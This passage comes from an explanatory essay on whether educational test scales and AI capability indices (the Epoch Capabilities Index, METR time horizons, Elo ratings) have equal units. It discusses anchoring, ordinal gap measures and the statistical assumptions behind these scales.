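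A high step and a low one differed by a factor of about 3 on Lord's cubic scale, and by a factor of between 2 and 3 in most grades on Ballou's new scale. Factors this large are therefore plausible, and a claim about growth that would reverse at a factor of 1.1 is hard to defend on the spacing of the scores alone.

Even this measure depends on the scale we start from. The exponential transformation looks extreme to a researcher who starts with logits, but it produces the ξ scale, on which the Rasch model is just as simple. If we convert NWEA's averages to that scale, the gain between eighth and ninth grade becomes almost five times the gain between second and third. A researcher who started with ξ would regard logits as the extreme transformation. Nielsen found a milder case of the same problem. The change in the Black-white mathematics gap could reverse only at k = 0.29 when he put both surveys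 on a common scale, but at about 0.06 when he standardised the scores within each survey, as many researchers do.

Ballou warns that without an independent standard for which transformations are reasonable, researchers may accept whichever ones leave their results intact. If the scale is supposed to record trade-offs between ability and difficulty, evidence about those trade-offs could provide that standard. If the trade-offs were regular across the whole range, that would rule out both Lord's scale and Ballou's as measures of them.

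That evidence would not settle which stretches are mild if the scale is meant to represent the value of what pupils learn. The National Research Council compares this with temperature, where a rise from 60 to 70 degrees Fahrenheit affects a person's comfort quite differently from a rise from 90 to 100. At its workshop, Doug Willms argued that children pass a critical point, usually by the end of third grade, when they move from learning to read to using reading to learn. A scale of value might rise steeply around that point and be fairly flat on either side.

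Bond and Lang defend some of their strangest scales on similar grounds. In their smaller survey, children had to pass a word recognition test before they could take the comprehension test, and the most common score in kindergarten and first grade was the highest one that fell short of passing. A scale with a large jump just above that score would look badly distorted beside the original, but it might be a sensible way to record which children can understand what they read.

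## What can be done without proof of equal intervals?

Researchers who doubt that test points are equal can replace them with a measure that has equal units, such as years of schooling or dollars of earnings. They can also look for a unit in the content of the test, use only the order of scores, or work with a rough estimate of the spacing between them.

### Units from outside the test

The economists Flavio Cunha and James Heckman tied children's test scores to adult outcomes in 2008, in a study of how skills develop. Economists call this method anchoring. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, explain it with an invented test. Suppose we know how much schooling children with each score eventually completed:

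| Score | Average years of schooling completed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0 |
| 11 | 11.1 |
| 12 | 11.3 |
| 13 | 12.0 |

Billy scores 10 and Sally 12. A year later, Billy scores 12 and Sally 13. Sally's lead has shrunk from 2 points to 1, but her lead in predicted schooling, the average years completed by children with the same score, has grown from 0.3 years to 0.7. The lead in schooling does not depend on how the test makers spaced the scores. If they had squared every score, children with 12 points would have had 144, but they would still have completed 11.3 years on average.

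Bond and Lang applied the method to the smaller of the two surveys in their earlier study of the gap between Black and white children. They knew how much schooling 3,853 of the children had completed. For each test and grade, they calculated the average schooling of these children at each score, then assigned that average to every child in the survey with that score.

Noisy tests make this harder. The more kindergarten scores depend on luck, the closer each child's predicted schooling will be to the average. That is sensible for one child, but it understates the gap between two large groups, because luck mostly cancels out within a group. Suppose the true gap between two groups is 1 year of predicted schooling in both kindergarten and third grade. If luck causes half of the variation in kindergarten scores, the groups' average predictions will differ by 0.5 years. If it causes only a fifth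 of the variation in third grade, they will differ by 0.8 years, and the gap will seem to have grown. Bond and Lang used each child's score on an earlier test to estimate this shrinkage and correct for it, assuming that luck on one test is unrelated to luck on another.

The table shows how many fewer years of schooling the scores predicted for Black children than for white children:

| Test | Kindergarten, uncorrected | Third grade, uncorrected | Kindergarten, corrected | Seventh grade, corrected |
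|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| Word reading | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

After the correction, the reading gap hardly changed, and the fall in the mathematics gap was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. When Bond and Lang combined three tests, the gap was 0.82 years in kindergarten and changed little through seventh grade. In the published version, Bond and Lang (2018) also conclude that race played no part in how the gap changed over these years. Black children did about as well later as their early scores predicted.

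Correcting for measurement error mattered more than expressing the reading gap in years of schooling. Without the correction, the gap in that unit still tripled between kindergarten and third grade. Bond and Lang think the growth that Fryer and Levitt had reported came mainly from measurement error in the early tests, which equal units alone would not have removed.

An anchored score is also a forecast of a later outcome, such as completed schooling, so it is an odd measure of what a child knows now. Bond and Lang imagine a government introducing an effective reading programme for all weak readers in second grade. Children with low kindergarten scores then complete more schooling, so the anchored gap in kindergarten also narrows, even though those scores were earned before any child entered the programme.

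For the same reason, this kind of scale cannot show how fast children learn. In every grade, the average prediction for a group of children equals the average schooling that the group will complete, so the typical child's score never rises. A researcher could instead ask what children could earn with their current skills, but Bond and Lang point out that almost no kindergartner could hold a job. Anchoring can help compare groups of children, but it does not replace a vertical scale.

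Anchoring scores to adult outcomes is better suited to comparing teenagers of the same age in different years. Nielsen anchored the scores of American teenagers from 1980 and 1997 to the adult outcomes of the 1980 group. On that scale, the gap between pupils from richer and poorer families narrowed by the equivalent of $30,000 to $50,000 in lifetime income, and of 2 to 5 percentage points in rates of finishing high school and college. These figures assume that a given score predicted the same outcomes for the 1997 group as for the 1980 group.

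### Which outcome should count?

The main objection to anchoring is that each outcome can produce a different scale. Bond and Lang also anchored the scores to the average earnings of people with each amount of schooling. If each year of schooling raised earnings by 10%, the kindergarten mathematics gap of 1.24 years would be worth about 12% of earnings, but on the earnings scale it was about 17%. The gap did not grow on either scale, but it might on a scale anchored to another outcome.

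Ballou quotes Meredith Phillips, who saw anchoring scores to outcomes as the only way to decide whether gains from different starting points are equal, but called it "very unsatisfactory" because the relation between scores and outcomes undoubtedly varies by outcome. Ballou adds that it would also vary by test. Each new test would need its own conversion, and researchers might have to wait years for the outcomes of the pupils who took it.

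Anchoring individual questions to later outcomes can even change the order of the pupils. Nielsen (2019), in *Test Questions, Economic Outcomes, and Inequality*, related each question directly to school completion and success in the labour market, and the resulting scales ranked pupils differently from the standard ones. *The Anatomy of a High-Return Question* (Moreno-Medina, Nielsen and Rodriguez, 2026) extends this work by examining which of the skills measured by a test matter most for later economic outcomes. Bond and Lang anchored total scores, so the constant gap they found may not hold on a scale that weights questions by how strongly they relate to later outcomes.

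Someone also has to decide whose outcomes count and how much. Ballou points out that even if only earnings mattered, a school system would have to decide what an extra dollar is worth to each pupil. It would also have to decide how much other benefits are worth, such as an appreciation of great literature, which a person may value only after acquiring it. Ballou thinks this approach gets the purpose of education wrong, because schools should give pupils knowledge and skills to use as they choose, and we should judge teachers by how well they do that.

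Some philosophers propose settling such choices by consulting the people a measure affects. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, objects that these philosophers assume, without evidence, that a quantity can be measured successfully in many ways to suit different groups. Early earthquake scales graded intensity partly by effects such as "general panic". According to Ohnesorge, seismologists succeeded in quantifying earthquake size only by keeping stakeholders' values out of the design and testing of their scales.

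This objection is weaker against anchored scores, because years and dollars have equal units no matter who chooses them. People could reasonably vote on whether a school system should give more weight to earnings or graduation, but a vote could not establish that two gains involve the same amount of learning.

We could also treat two gains as equal if they require the same amount of teaching. Grade equivalents do this crudely, since their unit is a year at school, whatever happens in that year. A better version would count the effort each gain normally takes, but Ballou doubts that anyone could measure it. Hours are easy to count, but the clarity of a teacher's explanations is at least as hard to measure as achievement. The teaching inputs that are easy to count also predict achievement poorly, which is largely why researchers became interested in value-added models.

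### Units from what children learn

Briggs and Peck propose starting with the content and building vertical scales on learning progressions, which are testable descriptions of how pupils' understanding of an idea usually develops. Their example is proportional reasoning, which they divide into seven levels. These range from sharing a collection of objects equally, in kindergarten or first grade, to interpreting the slope of a line as a rate of change, at the end of eighth grade.

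In one question for the fifth level, pupils share four pounds of food equally among ten chickens. Pupils at this level can explain why each share is both a tenth of the food and four tenths of a pound. The first five levels come from the work of Jere Confrey and colleagues, who reviewed earlier research and interviewed 52 pupils. Parents could use a report based on such a scale to see what their child has learned to do, which they can't see from a gain of 12 points in "mathematics".

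The levels of a learning progression are ordered, but the step from level 4 to level 5 need not equal the step from level 6 to level 7. A hard question at one level may also be as difficult as an easy question at the next, so the boundaries between levels are not sharp. Briggs and Peck acknowledge that a learning progression does not guarantee equal intervals.

Equal intervals can be easier to test when the test maker knows in advance what should make a question harder. For example, a pupil can simplify a problem about four pounds and ten chickens to two pounds and five chickens, but can't do the same with seven pounds and twelve chickens. If changing the numbers reduced the log-odds of success equally for weak and strong pupils, that would be evidence of the regular trade-offs that conjoint theory requires. A different effect on the two groups would be evidence against a simple additive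 scale.

A coherent scale covers only a narrow part of a subject. Confrey's group found 18 progressions in the Common Core mathematics standards, so a school that wanted to measure growth in all of mathematics would need many scales and some way of weighting them. Children also learn by different routes. Briggs and Peck acknowledge that tests built around one likely route may make teaching more uniform, and that pupils whose schools teach topics in a different order may find some questions unusually hard.

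### Units from information theory

James Ramsay, Marie Wiberg and colleagues take their unit from information theory, which measures how surprising an event is. The surprisal of an event with probability P is:

S = −log₂ P

An event with a 50% chance has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a 25% chance has a surprisal of 2 bits. As a pupil's ability rises, a right answer becomes less surprising and a wrong answer more surprising.

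If we plot the surprisals of all the possible answers to all the questions on a test, each pupil is a point in a space with many dimensions. As ability rises, the point moves along a curve. The distance between two pupils is the length of the curve between them, or arc length:

length = ∫ √( Σ (dS/dθ)² ) dθ

The sum covers every possible answer to every question, and the integral runs from one pupil's ability to the other's. Replacing θ with its exponential, or with any other smooth increasing transformation, leaves the length unchanged because each pupil keeps the same chances of success and so stays at the same place on the curve.

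This is a real answer to the complaint that anyone can respace θ. But the lengths depend on the decision to plot surprisals. We could plot the chances themselves, and the length of that curve would be just as immune to respacing. For a single Rasch question of difficulty 0, the two methods disagree about which of two gains is larger:

| Rise in ability | Rise in the chance of success | Arc length in surprisals |
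|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 23 percentage points | 1.06 bits |
| 2 to 3 | 7 percentage points | 1.33 bits |

The first gain is more than three times as large as the second when measured by the chances, but smaller when measured by surprisals. Arc length therefore defines equal units, but it doesn't show that either gain involves more learning. It also depends on the test, because adding or replacing questions changes the curve.

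The 2024 paper that introduced the related bit scales describes them as ratio scales, which have a meaningful zero as well as equal units. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure information about answers to a particular test. A fixed definition also helps in comparing models that use different versions of θ. But two gains of 1 bit may not require the same teaching or be equally useful to the pupil.

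### Growth and gaps from order alone

Student growth percentiles need only the order of the scores. A state can make them less relative by comparing this year's pupils with an earlier group. If pupils now learn more than that group did, most of them can be above the 50th percentile, which partly answers the objection that some teachers must always get poor ratings. The Center for Assessment cites this use and notes that states can also calculate how much growth a child needs to reach a proficiency standard. Neither calculation shows whether a child learned more in sixth grade than in seventh.

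Ballou proposes a similar approach for judging teachers. It compares every pupil in a teacher's class with every comparable pupil elsewhere and counts who has the higher score. The result is a statistic called Somers' d:

d = (pairs in which the teacher's pupil is ahead − pairs in which that pupil is behind) / all pairs

Suppose a teacher's three pupils score 12, 18 and 40, and four comparable pupils elsewhere score 10, 15, 20 and 30. The teacher's pupils are ahead in 7 of the 12 pairs and behind in 5, so d is 2/12, or about 0.17. d stays the same under every increasing transformation of the scores.

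The drawback of this stability is that d ignores any change in scores that leaves the order of pupils the same. If the best pupil had scored 31 instead of 40, d would still be 0.17, although the class average would be 3 points lower. If the middle pupil had scored 21 instead of 18, a change only a third as large, d would double to 0.33, because that pupil would overtake the one with 20. Ballou sees some merit in this, because the method favours teachers who help many pupils over those who produce large gains for a few. But he acknowledges that ordinal methods discard valuable information if the scale does have equal intervals.

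He tried the method on 237 fifth-grade mathematics teachers in a large southern district. To account for earlier achievement, he compared pupils only with others in the same tenth of fourth-grade scores. He also rated the teachers with a standard regression, which treats the scores as having equal intervals. Of the 59 teachers in the top quarter under one method, 47 were also in the top quarter under the other. If the district paid a bonus to the top quarter, 24 teachers would receive it under one method but not the other. Three teachers were in the top quarter under one method and the bottom quarter under the other.

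The disagreements could matter a great deal to individual teachers, but we cannot attribute them all to unequal intervals. The two methods also adjust for earlier scores differently, and extreme scores have more influence on the regression.

Some researchers try to keep information about the size of gains by dividing each pupil's gain by the average gain of pupils who started at a similar level, a method Ballou calls binning. This makes the results less sensitive to the scale's original spacing, but only because it treats the average gains at different starting levels as equal. If strong pupils learn more than weak ones, the results won't show the difference.

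### Measuring gaps without a scale

Andrew Ho, Edward Haertel and Sean Reardon have developed ways of measuring the gap between two groups from the order of the scores. Ho and Haertel called such measures metric-free. They start with P, the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other. A common version converts this chance into a number that resembles a gap in standard deviations:

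V = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

A share P of the area under a standard bell curve lies to the left of Φ⁻¹(P). If some increasing transformation of the scores would give both groups bell curves with the same spread, V is the gap between their averages on the transformed scale, in standard deviations.

We can apply this to Bond and Lang's earlier example of four children learning to read. At first, the two Black children have no skills and two skills, and the two white children have one and two. A year later, each child has learned one more. The gap in average scores stays the same, shrinks or grows, depending on how Bond and Lang space the skills. Pairing each white child with each Black child gives four pairs. The white child is ahead in two, behind in one and tied in one. If the tie counts as half, P is 62.5% and V is 0.45. Neither changes over the year, because the children stay in the same order.

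This shows that any change in the gap came from the spacing. Someone who considers recognising letters (the second skill) a much bigger step than reciting the alphabet (the first) could still reasonably conclude that the gap had become more serious, but V cannot show that because it uses only order.

Even with a metric-free measure, we face the question of equal units when we compare the sizes of changes. Suppose P rises from 60% to 70% in one state and from 80% to 90% in another. Both changes are 10 percentage points, but V rises by 0.38 in the first state and by 0.62 in the second. The order of the scores is enough to show that both gaps grew, but whether the second grew more depends on whether we use P or V.

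Measurement error also remains a problem, because more luck in the scores moves P closer to 50%. If a test for third graders is more reliable than one for kindergartners, the metric-free gap can grow even when the real differences between the children have not changed.

### Between order and equal intervals

Larroulet Philippi (2022), in *On Measurement Scales*, argues that most real scales probably fall between having equal intervals and carrying no information about distance, though much of this discussion assumes one or the other. For example, a researcher may know that a scale's steps are unequal but that no step is three times as long as another. Treating the scale as ordinal would ignore that limit on how much the steps differ.

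Larroulet Philippi argues that a higher calculated average usually gives some evidence that one group really has more of the attribute, even without proof that the intervals are equal. If the intervals are certainly equal, that evidence is conclusive. The average would provide no evidence only if we were certain that the intervals were wildly unequal, and researchers rarely have grounds for that certainty. "Ordinal" could instead mean complete ignorance about the intervals, but Larroulet Philippi answers that this is also an extreme position, which few researchers are in.

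Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, the standard example of an ordinal scale, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which. Friedrich Mohs believed that the steps, apart from the last, were similar enough for rough calculations, and later physical research largely supported him. This is only limited encouragement for achievement tests, because physicists could study hardness in other ways, while psychometricians have no accepted independent measure of achievement to check the spacing against.

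We can settle some comparisons if we know how the length of the steps changes along the scale. In the earlier example, one class had three scores of 20 and the other had scores of 5, 18 and 34. The first class had the higher average until we squared the scores. If we knew that steps higher up the scale were never longer than steps lower down, we could rule out squaring, and the first class would have the higher average on every scale that was still possible. But Ballou suspects that IRT compresses the top of the scale. If so, the higher steps should be longer, and the squared scores might be closer to the truth.

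Pupils' answers can also supply limits on distance. The table that satisfied double cancellation gave these chances of success:

| | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faye | 92% | 80% | 60% |
| Eli | 77% | 55% | 31% |
| Dina | 50% | 27% | 12% |

Eli's 55% on the medium question is higher than Dina's 50% on the easy one, so Eli's lead over Dina is larger than the step in difficulty from easy to medium. Eli's 31% on the hard question is higher than Dina's 27% on the medium one, so Eli's lead is also larger than the step from medium to hard. But it is smaller than the two steps combined, because Dina's 50% on the easy question is higher than Eli's 31% on the hard one.

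The same three comparisons hold between Faye and Eli (80% against 77%, 60% against 55%, and 77% against 60%). Both leads are therefore longer than the larger step and shorter than the two steps combined, and the two steps combined are at most twice as long as the larger step. So if these pupils and questions have an additive scale, neither lead can be twice as large as the other. This is less than an interval scale requires but much more informative than the order of the three pupils, and more questions could narrow the range of possible ratios between the leads.

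Limits of this kind would settle some arguments about growth. NWEA's reading gains are 14.7 points between second and third grade and 1.9 between eighth and ninth. If evidence showed that no part of the scale was stretched more than three times as much as any other, the earlier gain would be between 2.6 and 23 times as large as the later one. We could then say that growth had slowed, though not by how much. The same limit would not settle closer comparisons, such as a gain of 4.0 points against one of 3.6.

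Evidence for the limit is hard to find. A researcher who assumes a factor of 3 without evidence is still making an unsupported claim about spacing, though a weaker one than equal intervals. Larroulet Philippi also notes that results by Louis Narens cast doubt on whether measurement theorists can prove representation theorems for scales between ordinal and interval, like those they have for the standard types. Larroulet Philippi avoids the need for such theorems by asking what researchers have reason to believe. That seems adequate for deciding which comparisons to trust, but it leaves "roughly equal" without a single definition that a test could satisfy.

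### Football numbers

Psychologists, sociologists, economists and medical researchers routinely average ordinal scores, although methodologists keep telling them not to. Frederic Lord famously defended the practice in 1953, more than twenty years before he proposed his cubic scale. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, he told a story about a professor who sells football players' shirt numbers from a machine. The first-year students complain that theirs are too low. A statistician compares the average of their numbers with that of all the numbers originally in the machine, and finds that a random selection would almost never have such a low average.

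The professor objects that the numbers are only labels, so nobody should add them. (Stevens had used the numbers on football players as his example of a nominal scale.) The statistician replies that "the numbers don't know that". The calculation works whatever the numbers stand for, and it answers the students' question.

Lord was right that a statistical test can be valid without equal intervals. A researcher can test whether chance alone could explain why one class has a higher average score than another, even if each point doesn't represent the same amount of learning. But critics have replied that his story doesn't justify conclusions about the attribute that a scale is supposed to measure. Annemarie Zand Scholten and Denny Borsboom argued in 2009 that although the numbers identify the players, the statistician's test is about the machine's bias towards low numbers, which does have an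 interval scale.

Similarly, a statistician may show that third graders gained more points on a vertical scale than seventh graders did, and that luck is an unlikely explanation, but a parent could not tell from this which children learned more.

People can still agree to treat the points as equal for a particular purpose, as proponents of the operational view recommend. For example, a district might offer tutoring to every pupil who gains fewer than 5 points in a year. The rule is easy to understand, and the district can judge it by whether the tutoring helps. But the choice of scale partly determines who gets the tutoring. If gains on the scale shrink in the higher grades, older pupils will qualify more often. On a scale that spreads out the higher scores, most of those who qualify might be younger. The district would need a reason to prefer one group to the other, and agreeing to call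 the points equal does not provide one.

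## Do scales of AI capability have equal units?

Researchers who measure AI progress face the same problem that led test makers to build vertical scales. They test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and no benchmark suits both weak and strong models. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 87% on the competition problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published these scores, estimates that most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years.

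Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. A vertical scale uses the questions two grades share to find the distance between the grades, and the ECI similarly uses AI models tested on both of two benchmarks to find the distance between them. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on the other, the second must be harder.

### The formula behind the index

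Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that an AI model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. This is the two-parameter IRT model applied to whole benchmarks rather than single questions, so it predicts the share of correct answers rather than the chance of a correct answer. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A benchmark has a steep slope when its tasks are all about equally hard, because AI models then go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them over a small range of capability.

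Ho and colleagues found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. As in IRT, the scores don't determine the zero or the unit, so they fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models score about 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points. Intervals that are equal on one scale are also equal on the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

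Other choices affect more than the labels. *Position* (2025) points out that under IRT two AI models with the same accuracy can get different abilities, because some questions count for more than others. In the ECI, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, even though no AI model's answers would change.

### Is every ten-point rise equally impressive?

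Epoch AI tells users that the scale is linear and that a 10-point rise should in theory be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. Part of this follows from the formula, because on any one benchmark a 10-point rise multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever it starts. The factor differs between benchmarks because their slopes differ.

Whether people should find the two rises equally impressive is another matter. Here are two rises of almost 10 points, from Epoch AI's published data:

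| Lower- and higher-rated AI model | ECI | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-30B, LLaMA-33B | 99.1 to 108.7 | GSM8K | 16% to 44% |
| Grok-3 mini, GPT-5 | 140.1 to 150.0 | FrontierMath | 6% to 25% |

FrontierMath contains very hard problems, many of which would take a professional mathematician hours. Someone could reasonably find the second rise far more impressive because so few people can solve those problems, while someone else might be more impressed by the first, which separates an AI model that solves few school problems from one that solves nearly half. The formula gives no reason to favor either judgment. Ballou's colleagues similarly disagreed about whether easy or hard mathematics questions took more learning.

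The closest thing to a test of the claim counts against it. When Ho and colleagues included older AI models, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the jump before it, yet they report that many people found it less impressive. They suggest this may be because people saw many other releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or because the estimates for early AI models rest on few scores. Both explanations are plausible, and they cite no survey of what people thought. But if the points are supposed to measure how impressive a model is, public reaction is evidence about the points, and a scale that stretched the lower jump by a factor of 1.7 would fit that reaction better.

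### A straight line fits as well as the curve

The spacing of the index comes from the logistic curve, so it matters whether the scores favour that curve over others. Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped straight line, on which a benchmark score rises steadily with capability from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side:

score = α(C − D), cut off at 0% and 100%

(D is now the capability at which the score starts to rise, not the halfway point.) The line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve for 86.4%. The curve fit better on two other measures, AIC and BIC. Ho and colleagues concluded that the two fit about equally well.

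This tie is unsurprising because a clipped line with a suitable slope stays within 6 percentage points of the logistic curve everywhere, while both formulas typically missed the actual scores by about 10 points. The scores are too noisy to determine which shape is right.

On a single benchmark, the logistic curve and the straight line can give very different distances. On the logistic curve, the rise from 1% to 7% is as long as the rise from 50% to 88%. On the straight line, the second rise is more than six times as long as the first. The choice of shape also affects the estimated distance between benchmarks. In Epoch AI's table of scores on three mathematics benchmarks, only five AI models have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. If these models were the only link between the two benchmarks, the estimated distance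 would depend almost entirely on the ends of the curve, where the line and the logistic disagree most. The full index has many other benchmarks, including some of intermediate difficulty that provide better links.

The tie therefore means that good fit is no reason to prefer the logistic spacing, but it doesn't show that the two spacings differ much. Plotting the capabilities from one fit against those from the other would show whether they do. If the points lay on a straight line, the two scales would differ only in their zero and unit, and every comparison of gains would come out the same. If the points lay on a curve, the size of gains in the curved part would depend on which formula we chose. The published comparison covers only how well each formula predicted scores.

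The plot may be nearly straight, because most AI models took several benchmarks and scored near the middle on some of them, where both curves are close to straight. If so, the broad shape of progress would be about the same under either curve, though the gap between two neighbouring AI models might differ.

But even a perfectly straight plot would not test a larger assumption that both fits make, which is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. There is no obvious reason why scores in chess, coding and geography should all rise with general capability in the same way. Without a shared shape, any increasing transformation of the index fits equally well, as with Mokken's scales for pupils.

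The index also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, an image-interpretation benchmark. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If one model is ahead in coding and another in images, their order depends on the benchmark, which a simple additive scale does not allow. Differences in slope could produce some reversals without ruling out equal intervals, but allowing for those differences would not account for reversals caused by models having different specialities.

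In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) complains that people who evaluate AI rarely use measurement theory. He proposes starting from the relation "at least as capable as" and checking which conditions that relation meets before assigning numbers. For the ECI, that would mean testing whether AI models keep the same order across benchmarks, and then whether differences in difficulty trade off consistently against differences in capability.

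### Minutes of human work

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI capability in human working time, a unit that comes from outside the test. It timed software engineers as they completed a set of programming and related tasks. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human, not the model. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes.

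Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's formula. If t is the time a task takes a person and p is the AI model's chance of success, then:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by b. The chance of success is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 raised to the power a/b. If b is 0.6 and the horizon is one hour, the AI model has a 65% chance of success on a half-hour task, 35% on a two-hour task and 23% on a four-hour task. This is again an IRT model, but it bases each task's difficulty on its measured length, whereas ordinary IRT would estimate difficulty from the answers.

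Ho and colleagues linked their capability scale to these minutes. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the AI models that METR had measured, and checked it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. The result was:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The table applies this formula to evenly spaced capabilities:

| Capability | AI model near this level | Time horizon | Gain |
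|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | GPT-3 | 0.4 minutes | – |
| 1.5 | GPT-4 | 2.6 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2.5 | o3 | 104 minutes | 88 minutes |

Each half-unit increase in capability multiplies the time horizon by about 6.3. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best AI models were improving by 0.55 units a year, which looks like steady progress. By the same formula, the time horizon was growing about 7.6-fold a year, or doubling roughly every four months, which looks explosive. Both descriptions fit the same models' successes and failures, so a reader's impression of how AI was developing could depend on which scale was charted.

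Under the formula, capability on Epoch's scale is roughly a straight-line function of the logarithm of minutes, but this doesn't establish which chart is right. The ECI would severely compress the top of the scale if true capability rose in proportion to minutes, whereas minutes would stretch it if true capability rose in proportion to the ECI.

### When ten times as long is a small step

METR usually plots time horizons on a logarithmic chart, where the step from 3 minutes to 30 is the same size as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether those two steps are equally hard for AI models. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve that could rise at different rates for different task lengths. The fitted curve converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI.

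The curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour was only slightly harder for AI models than one that takes a few minutes. A small improvement could therefore raise an AI model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger one. The flexible curve predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures, though for most individual AI models the difference in prediction was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

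Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model is a Rasch model, so it gives each AI model an ability in log-odds. They found that, after a change of zero and unit, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their corrected time horizons matched METR's figures less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a fairly good chart of Rasch ability whose labels, in minutes, are wrong for AI models in the range from 2 to 30 minutes. Equal vertical distances on it would then represent equal changes in log-odds.

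That reading still requires the Rasch model to be true. Nguyen and Fithian assumed that one number for each AI model and one for each task describe the results well enough. This is easier to check for AI models than for pupils, because an AI model can attempt the same task repeatedly without remembering it, whereas a pupil usually answers a question once. METR had each AI model attempt each task several times. If the straight-line formula were correct and the attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Tasks of the same length clearly differ in difficulty, and Nguyen and Fithian also had to allow for AI models being unexpectedly good or bad at particular tasks. Such quirks could violate the cancellation conditions.

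### Elo ratings

AI researchers also borrow a scale from chess. Under the Elo system, the chance that player A beats player B depends on the difference between their ratings:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. For AI, a "game" is often a vote in which a person sees answers from two models and picks the better one. Apart from the size of the unit, the Elo formula is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of a question.

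Elo points have equal intervals in the sense that, if the Elo formula holds, a 100-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor for a weak AI model as for a strong one. Game results can test the formula. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should beat C 76% of the time. If A won only 68% of those games, the formula would be wrong.

The unit still depends on the contest. Suppose half the voters start tossing a coin instead of reading the answers. An AI model that had won 64% of its comparisons now wins 57%, and its lead shrinks from 100 points to about 49, although neither model has changed. Odds of winning are also a strange measure of how much better something is. A chess program that beats a grandmaster 1,000 times for every loss leads by 1,200 points, but few people would call it 1,000 times as good at chess. The odds may be all that anyone cares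 about in a competition, but someone who wants a program to write software cares more about what the software does.

### The argument that no scale is linear in capability

Gregory Lewis, whom Nguyen and Fithian mention among the critics of METR's chart, argued in August 2026 that every existing measure of AI has the same problem, because none is linear in capability. Inferring capability from a score depends on two connections. The score has to reflect a definite quantity, such as skill at answering mathematics questions, and that quantity has to correspond to what we care about, such as skill at mathematics. Loose connections are enough to support a claim that one AI model is better than another, but both have to be almost exact to support a claim about how much better.

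Lewis compares the ECI with IQ because both summarise a tendency to do well on many tests at once, and both get their intervals from statistical assumptions. He thinks the ECI's closest human counterpart is the vertical scale. Both join tests of different difficulty to cover a wide range, and on both, the choice of method can determine whether growth appears to speed up or level off. In his view, AI researchers are trying to build such a scale with much worse data. A test of human ability may draw on hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people. The ECI uses around 50 benchmarks, each treated as one question, and around 200 AI models, most of them tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

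This comparison seems right that the data are weak. For example, only five AI models connect GSM8K with OTIS Mock AIME. Lewis sees the assumption that all benchmarks share one shape as a bigger problem than the choice of a logistic curve. He expects that another reasonable curve would leave the general picture much the same.

He would also not be satisfied by a set of benchmarks that fitted the Rasch model perfectly. The scale would have equal intervals, but they would be intervals of log-odds on benchmark questions. Ballou drew the same distinction in his example of workers and machines, where the theorist's scale was sound but the firm could still prefer the engineer's.

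Lewis argues that time horizons, measured in minutes, cannot be linear in capability because the implications would be implausible. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that single update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same implausible result will recur for as long as updates keep more than doubling the time horizon, because each increase will be larger than the entire previous value.

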